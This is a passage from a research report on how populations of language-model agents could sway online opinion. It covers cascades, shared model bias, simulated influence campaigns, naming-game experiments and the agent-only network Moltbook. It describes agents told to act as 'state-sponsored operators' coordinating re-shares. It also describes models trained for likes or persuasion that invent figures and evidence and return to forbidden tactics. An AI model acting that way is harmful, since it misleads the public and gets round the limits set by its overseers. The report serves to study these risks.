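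A cascade amplifies the earliest posts, whichever side they take, so like correlation it does not inherently favor either side. Across many unrelated questions, wrong cascades would err in unrelated directions. Cascades would push consistently toward one side only if the early posts tended to favor it, and a model's lean could cause that. Suppose there is no right answer, each agent's own inclination favors one side 60% of the time, and the agents follow the same rule as before. Then about 63% of topics will end in a cascade toward that side. The overall lean has barely grown, but on each topic the agents now look almost unanimous.

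Bikhchandani and colleagues stress that cascades break easily because they rest on the information of only a few people. A public announcement or a person with a much better signal can overturn one. If people could see each other's signals and not only their choices, a long enough run of contrary signals would also reverse a cascade.

Language-model agents differ from the people in the model in several ways, and these differences do not all have the same effect. Agents that run on the same language model do not have independent signals, so when the first two agree, a third may be counting one opinion twice. Agents also do not calculate probabilities as the people in the model do. An agent that copies each version in proportion to how often it sees it, as those on the German wikis roughly did, will still sometimes write the minority version after seeing nine examples of the other, so the minority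 version can survive.

Agents can read reasons as well as choices, which should make wrong cascades easier to reverse. But a reason copied from an earlier post adds no new evidence. On political questions, there may be no correct answer for the signals to indicate, or an operator may want attention more than accuracy.

Agents also see only the earlier activity that a platform selects for them. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) points out that social influence need not lead to a cascade unless agents' choices affect what later agents see. A recommender system that promotes popular posts creates this feedback. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) examined networks in which each agent saw how many of the accounts it followed had shared a post before deciding whether to share it. How far a post spread depended on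 both the network and the post. The number of contacts mattered as well as the fraction that had shared, so three sharers out of three and thirty out of thirty had different effects. The researchers could predict whole cascades from measurements of a single agent, provided they measured it in its social setting. Before thousands of people run a model's agents, a developer could perhaps use such measurements to estimate how readily the agents will herd.

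### How alike the models are

A shared model can strongly push agents the same way only if it gives different people similar texts, and the effect reaches further if models from different companies also produce similar texts. The best-known evidence comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), in which Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots. For 100 of these requests, they sampled 50 answers from each of 25 models, using settings that make a model choose its words fairly randomly. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored how similar the embeddings were, with 1 meaning that two embeddings point in the same direction.

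In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, and some shared whole phrases. A DeepSeek model and an OpenAI model both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average.

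These scores need a null model, an estimate of how similar the answers would be without the effect in question. As a reference, Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of answers to different requests, 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that any two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar than that. They looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In one of the original tests, about 61% of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8. That share is two to three times the new baseline, so a real effect remains, but it is much smaller than the first comparison suggested.

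Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters, river and weaver, but weavers appeared in only 13.6% of these answers, and many other images appeared less often still. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may just be repeating a common human comparison. A sample of human answers would settle this, but when Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online, they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

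*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both answer a multiple-choice question wrongly choose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one set of 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on another set, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this continues, variety among companies will become a weaker safeguard as models improve.

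The amount of excess agreement also depends on the choice of null model. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyzed the same two sets of questions, allowing for some questions being harder than others. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. This could mean that the models are not unusually alike, but the excess also vanished when only OpenAI's models were analyzed, which one would expect to resemble each other. The method treats a question as hard if all the models in the sample make the same mistake on it, so the more complete a monoculture is, the harder it is to detect.

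This dispute matters less for influence on readers than for the study of models. If a thousand agents make the same mistake about a rent law, their readers see it a thousand times, whether the agents made it because the law is confusing or because they learned from the same data. The explanation matters more to an investigator who has to decide whether a thousand matching posts are suspicious.

Several studies have applied the effective-number formula to their results. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models worth 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise the total above about 2.6. Panels that Kohli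 simulated from the human answers were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) enlarged the panel to 32 models and still found it worth only 2.0 to 2.2 votes.

Results differ somewhat on other tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that 16 models from five families were worth 4.7 independent votes, and reported a correlation of only 0.21 among ten models on one set of tasks. *RoPoLL* (2026) measured correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 among 13 models, which would limit a panel of any size to between 1.4 and 2 independent votes. All of these correlations are well above the 0.05 in the parking example. But they are correlations between errors in judging, and agents that write posts for different people could be considerably less alike.

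A task with no single correct answer is closer to opinion writing. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models from ten families 15 invented psychotherapy cases and asked each model for its own reading, with a choice of ten schools of therapy. Measured by embeddings, the 16 models' answers had as much variety as 1.69 distinct readings, compared with 1.43 for one model answering repeatedly. The instructions fixed the structure of the answers, which probably made them more similar, as Schaeffer and colleagues' baseline would suggest. But the single model had the same instructions, so the comparison is fair, and it shows that fifteen more models added very little variety.

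### Whether the models share a political lean

Similar texts push opinion only if they favor a side. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' texts do, using the kind of request an operator might make. They combined 3,916 templates from real requests for writing help, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues in neutral, positive and negative wording. They ran 636,000 of the resulting 2.49 million prompts on eight models from four families.

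When the wording was neutral, each model took a single stance in at least half of its answers on more than 70% of the issues, though that stance was often neutral. GPT-4o-mini had a majority stance on 180 issues. It was neutral or ambivalent on 69 of them, including the ethics of abortion, and consistently favored or opposed something on the other 111. Some of those stances are uncontroversial, such as opposition to domestic violence, but others, such as support for gender-inclusive language, divide voters.

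The models also took similar stances to one another. On a scale from 0 (identical patterns of stances) to 1 (completely different), the two least similar models were 0.02 apart. Röttger and colleagues were able to compare the models with US voters on 20 issues, using answers voters had given on a political website. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 issues, and more extreme than the voters of either party on ten. For example, Democrats were almost evenly split on the death penalty, while all the models clearly opposed it. The exact distance from each party is uncertain because the website's users were volunteers and 20 issues are few, but this does not affect the finding that the models are similar to one another.

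China was the main exception. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, mostly wrote positively about China's political system and was often neutral about its internet restrictions, while the other models leaned negative on both. On such issues, agents running on Chinese and American models would partly cancel each other out.

Questionnaire results are less stable. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) placed all the models it tested on the economic left and socially liberal side of the Political Compass, a widely used online test, with little variation between models. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the same test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages, varying the wording, answer format and other details across 300 configurations. Most models still leaned left and libertarian on average, but the instructions, language and answer format changed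 the results considerably. A single questionnaire result is therefore weak evidence about any one model. The lean that remains after averaging over hundreds of variations is better evidence, because a population of agents would also be a kind of average. These studies tested models that are no longer the leading ones, so they do not show how strongly current models lean.

The cause of the lean is uncertain. *The Hidden Bias* attributes it to training data that overrepresents progressive views. Röttger and colleagues cite an experiment in which training models to be truthful gave them a left-leaning bias, but say their own results cannot show the cause. If either explanation is right, the lean was unintended.

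### Whether different users restore variety

Real agents have different operators, who write different prompts in different languages and may give their agents a persona. One might expect these differences to remove most of the similarity between agents.

When models share a political lean, an operator can still override it by asking for a particular stance. GPT-4o-mini consistently complied on 167 of the 212 issues in IssueBench when asked to write about the issue as a good thing, and on 197 when asked to write about it as a bad thing. It often hedged by mentioning the other side, and models were harder to move on issues where their default was strong. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) shifted models' political answers in five languages by intervening while the models ran. Prompts can also shift a model's lean less directly, and *POW* (2025), in a review of earlier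 work, describes models whose lean changed with the language of the prompt or the demographic details in it.

Variety unrelated to the stance helps much less. IssueBench drew its templates from many real users' requests for things like essays, songs and spy films, and the lean still appeared across them. Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the answer options and made the models' output more random, but the nine models were still worth about 2.2 votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined different models and prompts into 21 judges of product data. The error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so a new prompt added little compared with a new family. An older study, *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024), found that more random settings widened the vocabulary of model-written reviews, but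 it remained far narrower than that of human-written reviews.

Personas have been the most promising remedy in the metaphor experiments. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of variety in the embeddings more than tripled. The most common idea also fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that they could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Most of the gain was in how the answers expressed their ideas. Similarly, two operators who both ask a model to write as a worried mother may get posts that express the same worries in different words.

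Human involvement does not reliably prevent this convergence either. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarizes experiments in which writers received story ideas from a language model. Readers rated their stories as more creative individually, but the stories resembled one another more.

As in the parking example, independent differences between agents average out in a large crowd, but the tendencies they share remain. Suppose that 80% of operators tell their agents which side to take and split evenly between the two. The other 20% leave the choice to the model, which writes in favor 80% of the time. Then 56% of all posts will be in favor. With 10,000 otherwise independent agents, chance would move that figure by only about one percentage point either way, so the tilt would be small but steady. To remove it, the operators who choose a side would have to lean against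 the model's default. The size of the tilt in practice depends on how many operators leave the stance open, which the experiments above do not measure.

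## Simulations and training experiments with language-model agents

On a real platform, outsiders can rarely tell which accounts are agents, what their operators asked for, or whether the agents know about one another. Researchers who build a simulation control all of this, so they can change one condition at a time and observe how the agents respond. The drawback is that the audience usually consists of language models too.

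### Ten agents with one goal

The simulated campaign by Orlando and colleagues tests fairly directly how much organization agents need. All fifty agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and spent fifty steps on an imitation of X, where they could post, comment, re-share and follow. The forty organic agents had profiles drawn from real Twitter users in the 2020 US election, half on the campaign's political side and half against it. At the start, only the ten campaign agents knew the hashtag they had to spread. At each step, an agent saw up to 100 recommended posts, half from accounts it followed and half picked at random from the others. The researchers ran each of three conditions ten times.

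In the Common Goal condition, where the campaign agents did not know their teammates, 83% of their re-shares were still of one another's posts. Each had nine teammates among the 49 other agents, so random re-sharing would have given about 18% if everyone posted equally often. Unequal posting can't plausibly explain the gap, because campaign agents would have had to post about 22 times as often as organic ones. Yet only 27% of the accounts they followed were in the campaign.

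Their posts were also more alike, with an average similarity of 0.86 compared with 0.63 among organic agents. The posts that two agents re-shared overlapped more too (0.27, compared with 0.11). Orlando and colleagues released an earlier version of the study in October 2025, with three runs per condition and almost the same results (82% of re-shares, similarities of 0.89 and 0.62, and overlaps of 0.28 and 0.11).

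The hashtag probably explains much of this. At the start, any account that used it had to be a teammate, so an agent trying to spread the hashtag would promote its teammates without looking for them. The agents also knew they were part of a larger effort, because their instructions described each of them as a "state-sponsored operator" in an "orchestrated influence campaign".

The other two conditions added more organization. In Teammate Awareness, the agents' instructions listed their teammates by name. In Collective Decision-Making, the agents also stopped every five steps to review their results and make three recommendations each. A separate program counted the recommendations and sent the five most popular to all the agents, which amounts to a vote on strategy.

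| Measure | Common goal only | Teammates named | Teammates named, plus voting | Organic agents (common-goal runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-shares that went to campaign agents | 83% | 96% | 95% | 25% |
| Comments that went to campaign agents | 47% | 64% | 73% | 14% |
| Similarity of posts within the group | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Overlap in re-shared posts within the group | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

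Telling agents who their teammates were brought re-sharing close to its maximum, so voting could increase it very little. Voting did make posts more alike and led agents to direct more comments to teammates. Orlando and colleagues conclude that telling agents who shares their goal works nearly as well as letting them deliberate.

Their prompts don't quite support the word "simply", because the instructions that named the teammates also told the agents that they "must actively coordinate" and that coordination "is not optional". The rise from 83% to 96% could come from the names, the order to coordinate, or both. Separating these effects would require a fourth condition that gave agents only the names.

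The extra organization had a smaller effect on the organic agents. They re-shared the average campaign post 0.75 times in the Common Goal condition, 1.02 times when the campaign agents knew their teammates and 1.19 times when the campaign agents also voted. Comments stayed at about 0.33 per post, and the campaign did not reach a more varied audience. The hashtag appeared in 42%, 47% and 54% of original posts in the three conditions, but the first figure varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 19 percentage points) that the increase may be due to chance. These engagement and hashtag figures are identical to those in the 2025 version, so they probably still come from three runs.

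One larger run per condition, with 100 campaign agents among 500, gave much the same results. Similarity was 0.86 with only a common goal, 0.91 with named teammates and 0.90 with voting, while the overlap in re-shares was 0.28, 0.32 and 0.40, respectively. Other simulators can handle campaigns of up to 100,000 agents, but someone still sets the objectives beforehand.

### The missing control group

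A person gave the agents their goal, so none of this is influence without an organizer. The experiment better shows how little else an organizer has to do. Managers at the Internet Research Agency had to arrange for accounts to promote one another, but here one prompt was enough.

To learn about agents with no organizer, we would want to know how alike these ten would have been without the campaign. The organic agents are a poor guide because, although they ran on the same model, half of them opposed the other half. If the baseline covers all forty organic agents, as it appears to, then 400 of the 780 possible pairs have one agent from each side. Posts from opposite sides of an election will usually be less alike than posts from the same side, whether or not anyone is running a campaign.

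The experiment lacks a control group of agents with the same model and similar personas but no campaign goal. If such agents' posts had a similarity of 0.80, most of the campaign's uniformity would come from the model and from shared politics, and a crowd of separately run supporters could look much like a campaign. If the figure were 0.65, the goal would account for most of the uniformity, and separately run agents would be much less of a concern. Researchers could get a partial answer without a new experiment by measuring similarity among only the twenty organic agents on the campaign's side.

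### Conventions that nobody proposed

Another kind of experiment has no campaign. In the naming game, which researchers have long used to study how languages and customs form, players meet in random pairs and each picks a name for the same thing. They gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. No player sees the whole group or gets a bonus if the group agrees.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 language-model agents play the game with ten letters as the possible names. Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Agents remembered their last five encounters, and their instructions mentioned a partner but not a group. Every agent in a group ran on the same model. The researchers tried three versions of Llama and one of Claude, and with all four the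 groups settled on a single letter. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) removed the explicit reward from the game, and a group of 24 GPT-4o agents still converged. This makes the result more relevant to social media, where agents don't earn points for using the same word as a stranger.

More surprisingly, Flint Ashery and colleagues found that a group can have a preference that its members do not show when tested alone. They gave Llama 3.1 agents a choice between Q and M. In 10,000 first moves, the agents picked M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The figure was 48.7% on the second move and 56.3% on the third, and M became increasingly likely to win as the game went on.

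The preference comes from how agents react to their own history. After a match, an agent almost always repeats its letter, and after a mismatch it almost always switches to its partner's. But an agent that has failed to match twice, first playing M and then Q, plays M next about 85% of the time, while one that played Q and then M returns to Q only 45% of the time. An agent with no memory never faces this situation, so testing one alone would not reveal the difference.

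This makes it harder to predict what a population of agents will do. The studies of political lean in the previous section sent models one request at a time. Agents that reply to one another for weeks might develop a lean that such tests miss, or lose one that the tests detect. However, these experiments used letters and did not test whether political opinions behave the same way.

Later work suggests that the problem grows with the number of agents. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) summarizes a follow-up by Flint and colleagues, who used eleven pairs of competing words and four models. Interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents had, or create one where they had none. As groups grew, the outcome became easier to predict, until every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. For the largest groups, the researchers replaced the language models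 with simple simulated agents that chose words with probabilities measured from each model.

A rough calculation shows why group size matters. If each agent's first pick favors one word 52% of the time, that word will get a majority of first picks only about 58% of the time in a group of 25, which is not much better than chance. In a group of 2,501, it will get a majority about 98% of the time. In an informational cascade, the first few choices can determine the outcome for everyone, even if they were made by chance. In a large naming game, by contrast, hundreds of pairs make their early choices separately, so much of the randomness averages out before the group settles on a word.

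Mixing models may not restore the balance. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) ran naming games with groups that combined models from seven families, and the stronger model's convention took over. The paper's explanation is that all the models tend to repeat whatever dominates their memory, but this tendency is stronger in larger ones. The previous section suggested that agents on Chinese and American models would partly cancel each other out on some issues, but that assumes the agents don't adapt to one another. If they do, the strongest model's lean could spread to the rest, at least on questions where operators have not told their agents what to say.

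An organizer could also exploit this tendency to adapt. Once a group had settled on a letter, Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always played the other one. The share needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) also found large differences between models. Two switched when 20% of agents kept using another name, five needed 30% or more, and two never switched at any share tested. Estimating how many planted agents it would take to steer a group therefore requires knowing the model.

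### Whether the agents already know the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the agents may not be forming conventions at all. The models were probably trained on the large published literature about coordination games. Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 models the game's rules to test whether they could recognize it. Most identified a coordination game and stated that the best move after a match is to repeat the same choice. Fewer, but still many, predicted that everyone would end up making the same choice. The agents could therefore be reproducing a result from their training data.

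In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) asked the models whether they were playing against one opponent or a whole population, and every answer was one opponent. A player who believes this and sticks to the first letter that works will delay agreement in the group, because other pairs will have started with other letters. The reply adds that a memorized script would not explain why the favored letter differs between models, or why groups of Llama 3.1 agents sometimes abandon an established letter without outside pressure.

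The reply is convincing about the group's preferences, which a model could not have learned from a textbook, but less convincing about agreement itself. The agents reach agreement mostly by repeating what worked and otherwise copying their partner, and a model could well have learned that habit from papers on coordination games.

The origin of the habit matters less for this report's question than for social science, because agents that conform because they have read about coordination still conform. But the origin does affect whether the result carries over to other settings. Agents that conform when a prompt resembles a textbook exercise, with two players and a table of payoffs, may not do so in a thread about a parking charge.

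Agents can also appear to form a convention when they merely share a habit. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* describes a naming game in which five models matched in every one of the first twenty encounters, always on the first of the ten names listed. So many matches were very unlikely to happen by chance, and the agents had no time to learn from one another. They shared a habit of picking the first option. Flint Ashery and colleagues had avoided this by shuffling the list for each agent at every encounter. Platforms don't usually shuffle their lists of trending topics, so a similar habit could send many agents to the same topic at the same time.

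### Training models to win attention

In the naming game, agents adapt to one another within a conversation, but the model stays the same. El and Zou trained the model, using a reward that many real operators would choose. The model wrote two social media posts about each of 1,024 news articles, with instructions to get as many likes as possible while staying faithful to the facts. Twenty simulated readers, all played by GPT-4o-mini, commented on both posts and chose the one they would like. The researchers then trained the model on the post that most readers preferred and the reasoning behind it, and discarded the other. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

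They did this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested the results on 1,024 new articles. The 7.5% gain in engagement they report is for Qwen with text feedback. It means the trained model's posts won 57.5% of contests against the untrained model's posts, where 50% would be a tie.

The same training produced the 188.6% increase in disinformation, a large percentage because the starting rate was so low. The share of Qwen's posts with disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Llama's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, or from about 80 posts to about 57, so Qwen still produced less disinformation than Llama after training. About 95% of Qwen's posts contained no disinformation, but an extra three posts in every hundred would add up on a platform with millions of posts a day.

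"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. Another model, GPT-4o, checked whether a post contained numbers or statistics that were not in the article, so the check would miss a false claim without a number. In one example, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model wrote that the attack had killed 80.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second set of simulated readers. The original readers had short biographies, while the new ones were described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in an urban or rural area.

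| Model and readers | Before training | Trained on winning posts | With text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, readers with biographies | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Qwen, readers with demographic profiles | 2.70% | 2.38% | 4.79% |
| Llama, readers with biographies | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Llama, readers with demographic profiles | 5.86% | 4.39% | 5.66% |

The untrained models wrote their posts without any input from the readers, so the two "before" figures for each model should estimate the same rate. They differ by 1.0 percentage points for Qwen and 1.9 for Llama, which roughly indicates how much the rates vary by chance. Qwen's increase with text feedback is probably too large to be chance, but chance may explain Llama's decrease. The safest reading is that competing for likes made Qwen invent more numbers when it was trained with text feedback, and did not make Llama invent more.

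The election results need a similar correction because the paper's summary combines results from two models. The 4.9% gain in vote share came from Llama, while the increases in disinformation and populist rhetoric came from Qwen. Qwen's vote share rose by only 2.4 percentage points under the training that produced those increases.

The increase in populist rhetoric is nevertheless the strongest evidence that the models moved in a common direction. It occurred in both models, under both kinds of training and with both sets of readers, and ranged from 6% to 25% in relative terms. With the readers who had biographies, for example, text feedback raised Qwen's rate from 26.7% to 29.9% and Llama's from 23.0% to 25.0%. The two models came from different companies but moved the same way because they were competing for the same votes, as the website owners in Veles may have done. But GPT-4o-mini played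 every voter, so the common direction may reflect how that one model responds rather than how any electorate would.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the closest later study, examines the problem in a courtroom setting. A model plays a prosecutor in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, and tries to persuade a simulated juror to convict. Its reward is the change in the juror's belief. Each case comes with a fixed list of evidence, which makes invented evidence easier to identify than in a social media post.

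With a stubborn juror, who began with a 10% belief in conviction, training raised the average shift in belief from 49 to 86 percentage points for the smaller of the two main models. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Both models also invented more when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, tasks neither had trained on. This effect is much larger than the one El and Zou found, and it supports their view that rewarding persuasion can encourage fabrication. However, Wei and colleagues trained only Qwen models as prosecutors, so their study does not explain why Llama behaved differently.

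Wei and colleagues also asked the models whether their own invented claims were true. The models became worse at identifying these claims as false as training went on, so some of the fabrication was error rather than deliberate deception. An operator who rewards persuasion could therefore spread falsehoods that neither the operator nor, in any useful sense, the model intended.

The remedies only partly worked. Lists of forbidden tactics helped at first, but the models went back to those tactics as training continued. Models trained to spot fabrications became very good at it but produced them almost as often as before. Subtracting points for forbidden tactics cut their use by more than half, but the models also lost much of their gain in persuasion. An operator competing for attention would have to accept that loss voluntarily, and rivals might not.

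### What simulated audiences can show about people

Whether a simulation is realistic depends on what it is supposed to represent. Agents in a naming game represent AI agents, and Flint Ashery and colleagues say explicitly that they are not using theirs as stand-ins for people. The forty organic agents in the simulated campaign and the twenty readers in El and Zou's experiment represent people, so their reactions need checking against those of real people.

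In the one direct check of simulated customers against real people, El and Zou showed people pairs of sales pitches, one written by Llama before training and one after training with text feedback. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), and the simulated customers had preferred it 55.9% of the time. El and Zou also cite a study in which GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual results. Together, these findings are good evidence that simulated readers can often predict which of two texts people will prefer on average.

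A reader can prefer one text to another without being influenced by either. Someone scrolling through a feed can ignore both posts, and someone who knows the subject may notice an invented number and trust the account less. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabrication, which might reduce the problem they found. A close match in sales also may not hold in politics, where readers already have loyalties.

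Twenty simulated readers may not provide twenty independent opinions, either. One of the example biographies describes Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and another describes an embittered actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. The demographic profiles combine ages, incomes and other traits at random, so as a group they do not resemble any real population. The same model simulates every reader, so the readers probably share many of its preferences, just as panels of model judges turned out to be equivalent to only a few independent votes.

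The simulated public in the campaign experiment seems to have been especially easy to influence. In the 2025 version, Orlando and colleagues report that more than 80% of the organic agents on the campaign's side adopted the hashtag after seeing it in about ten posts or fewer. By contrast, people who saw the Internet Research Agency's tweets in 2016 showed no detectable change in opinion, though using a hashtag is not the same as changing one's mind. Orlando and colleagues advise against treating their results as estimates of real-world impact. A fifth of their simulated users belonged to the campaign, far more than on a real platform, and there were no moderators to remove them.

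When the campaign agents discussed strategy, they decided to promote successful posts, keep their message consistent, share key phrases and support one another. Orlando and colleagues note how closely this resembles real influence operations. But Barrie and Törnberg warn that any simulation that reproduces a known social pattern may only be reproducing the model's training data, and that objection applies here as well. A model trained on text about troll farms and told to act as a state-sponsored operator can copy the strategies described in that text. The simulation is therefore weak evidence that such strategies arise by themselves, although copying them would serve someone organizing a troll farm just as well.

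Simulations are therefore better at comparing conditions than at predicting the size of an effect. If agents with named teammates re-share one another's posts more than agents without them, we learn something about the agents even if the audience is unrealistic. Measuring how many people would change their minds requires experiments with people. El and Zou tested only their sales pitches on people, and used only simulated readers to judge their news posts and campaign speeches.

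## Observations of Moltbook, an AI-only social network

Moltbook is a social network on which only AI agents are supposed to post. It opened in late January 2026 and works like Reddit. Agents post in topic communities called submolts, comment on one another's posts and vote them up or down, while people can only read. Moltbook's agents belong to thousands of people who set them up for their own reasons, whereas simulated agents come from one research team.

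Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) describes how it works. The operator can choose any language model and writes the agent's character into a text file called SOUL.md, which the program loads every time the agent becomes active. Other files hold the agent's memories and recurring tasks.

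An OpenClaw agent wakes on a schedule called the heartbeat and works through a checklist. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains how Moltbook uses this. The operator installs an add-on that puts Moltbook on the agent's checklist. At each check, the agent downloads a file of instructions from Moltbook's server and follows them. It looks at the feed and may comment or post. Moltbook shortened the interval between checks from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February.

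### Why it looked like a natural test

Moltbook's instructions encouraged agents to take part, with lines such as "communities need participation to thrive", but did not ask them to persuade anyone. The agents' operators did not need to know one another. If the agents had still converged on an opinion, that would have been close to organizationless influence.

Within days of Moltbook's launch, agents appeared to be writing about their own consciousness, posting manifestos against humanity and founding Crustafarianism, a religion with lobsters and molting as its symbols. Screenshots spread quickly on other platforms, and Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity".

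It is unclear how many people operated the agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, all but eight of them linked to only one agent each, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But one person can open many X accounts, so these links don't establish the number of operators. The accounts had a median of zero followers, and 71% had neither a profile picture nor a biography. The security company Wiz, which discovered that Moltbook had left its database unprotected, counted about 17,000 people behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 agents each.

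*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found signs of shared ownership in 3,734 of 27,269 agents (13.7%), such as numbered names, duplicate posts or activity at the same times. Activity at the same times is weak evidence, since a common schedule could also cause it. Duplicate posts are stronger evidence, and in the largest case 136 accounts posted an identical cryptocurrency command 2,411 times.

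It is also unclear how many of the posts came from agents. The unprotected database let anyone post under any agent's name. Even without that flaw, an operator could tell an agent what to write.

### Telling agents from people by their timing

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate what agents did by themselves from what people prompted. The study covers 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents, from Moltbook's launch to 10 February. Li reasoned that an agent following its heartbeat posts at regular intervals, and that a person telling it to post immediately disrupts that pattern.

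To measure regularity, Li used the coefficient of variation of the time between an account's posts:

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{s}{\bar{x}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average interval and $s$ is the standard deviation, which measures how far the intervals typically lie from that average. Suppose that one account leaves 4, 4.5, 3.5 and 4 hours between posts. The average is 4 hours, the standard deviation is about 0.35 hours, and the coefficient is 0.09. A second account leaves 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours. Its average is also 4 hours, but its standard deviation is about 4.6 hours and its coefficient is 1.16.

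Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous, accounts above 1.0 as human-influenced, and those in between as ambiguous. Only 9,838 accounts, or 18%, had the five posts needed for classification. Of these, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% human-influenced and 29.9% ambiguous.

### What else makes timing irregular

An agent can wake on a regular schedule and still post at irregular intervals. If it wakes exactly every four hours and posts with probability $p$ each time, with no human involvement, the coefficient of variation of the intervals between its posts is $\sqrt{1-p}$. An agent that posts half the times it wakes has a coefficient of about 0.71, which Li would call ambiguous. To count as autonomous, it would have to post more than three quarters of the times it wakes.

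This alone cannot push an agent's score above 1.0, but other interruptions can, such as when the agent reaches a rate limit, its operator shuts the laptop or it runs out of paid model usage. Moltbook's own change of schedule could also do so. An agent that posted at every heartbeat, every four hours for five days and then every 30 minutes for five days, would score about 1.24, and Li would classify it as human-influenced even though no human had intervened.

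Zerhoudi and colleagues measured the timing of posts and comments by the 100 most active agents. They classified 99 as irregular, but many of these agents left less than a minute between actions. The busiest performed 58,995 actions with a median interval of 0.012 seconds, which is faster than a person can type. An agent with irregular timing can therefore be fully automated, although a person may well have started the script.

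Zhang and colleagues used timing differently, taking a peak in activity during North American and European business hours as indirect evidence that people were running most agents interactively. But autonomous agents would produce the same pattern if they ran on laptops that their owners closed at night.

Li's timing classes did not match other signs of human influence. Promotional language, talk of completed tasks and forced remarks about being an AI were about equally common in every class. The X accounts behind the agents, including apparently disposable ones, did not differ noticeably between classes either. Li concludes that each signal captures a separate aspect of human influence, but it is at least as plausible that timing is a poor measure of it.

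Li therefore relies mainly on evidence from a shutdown. After the security breach, Moltbook went offline and canceled every agent's login, so operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that human-operated agents returned first.

This test has several problems:

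- Every agent needed a person to reconnect it, so the order of return shows which operators were paying attention, not who wrote the posts.
- Li also reports that 47.9% of accounts were autonomous on 3–6 February, and explains this by saying that heartbeat-driven agents resumed before human operators did. That is the opposite of the other claim.
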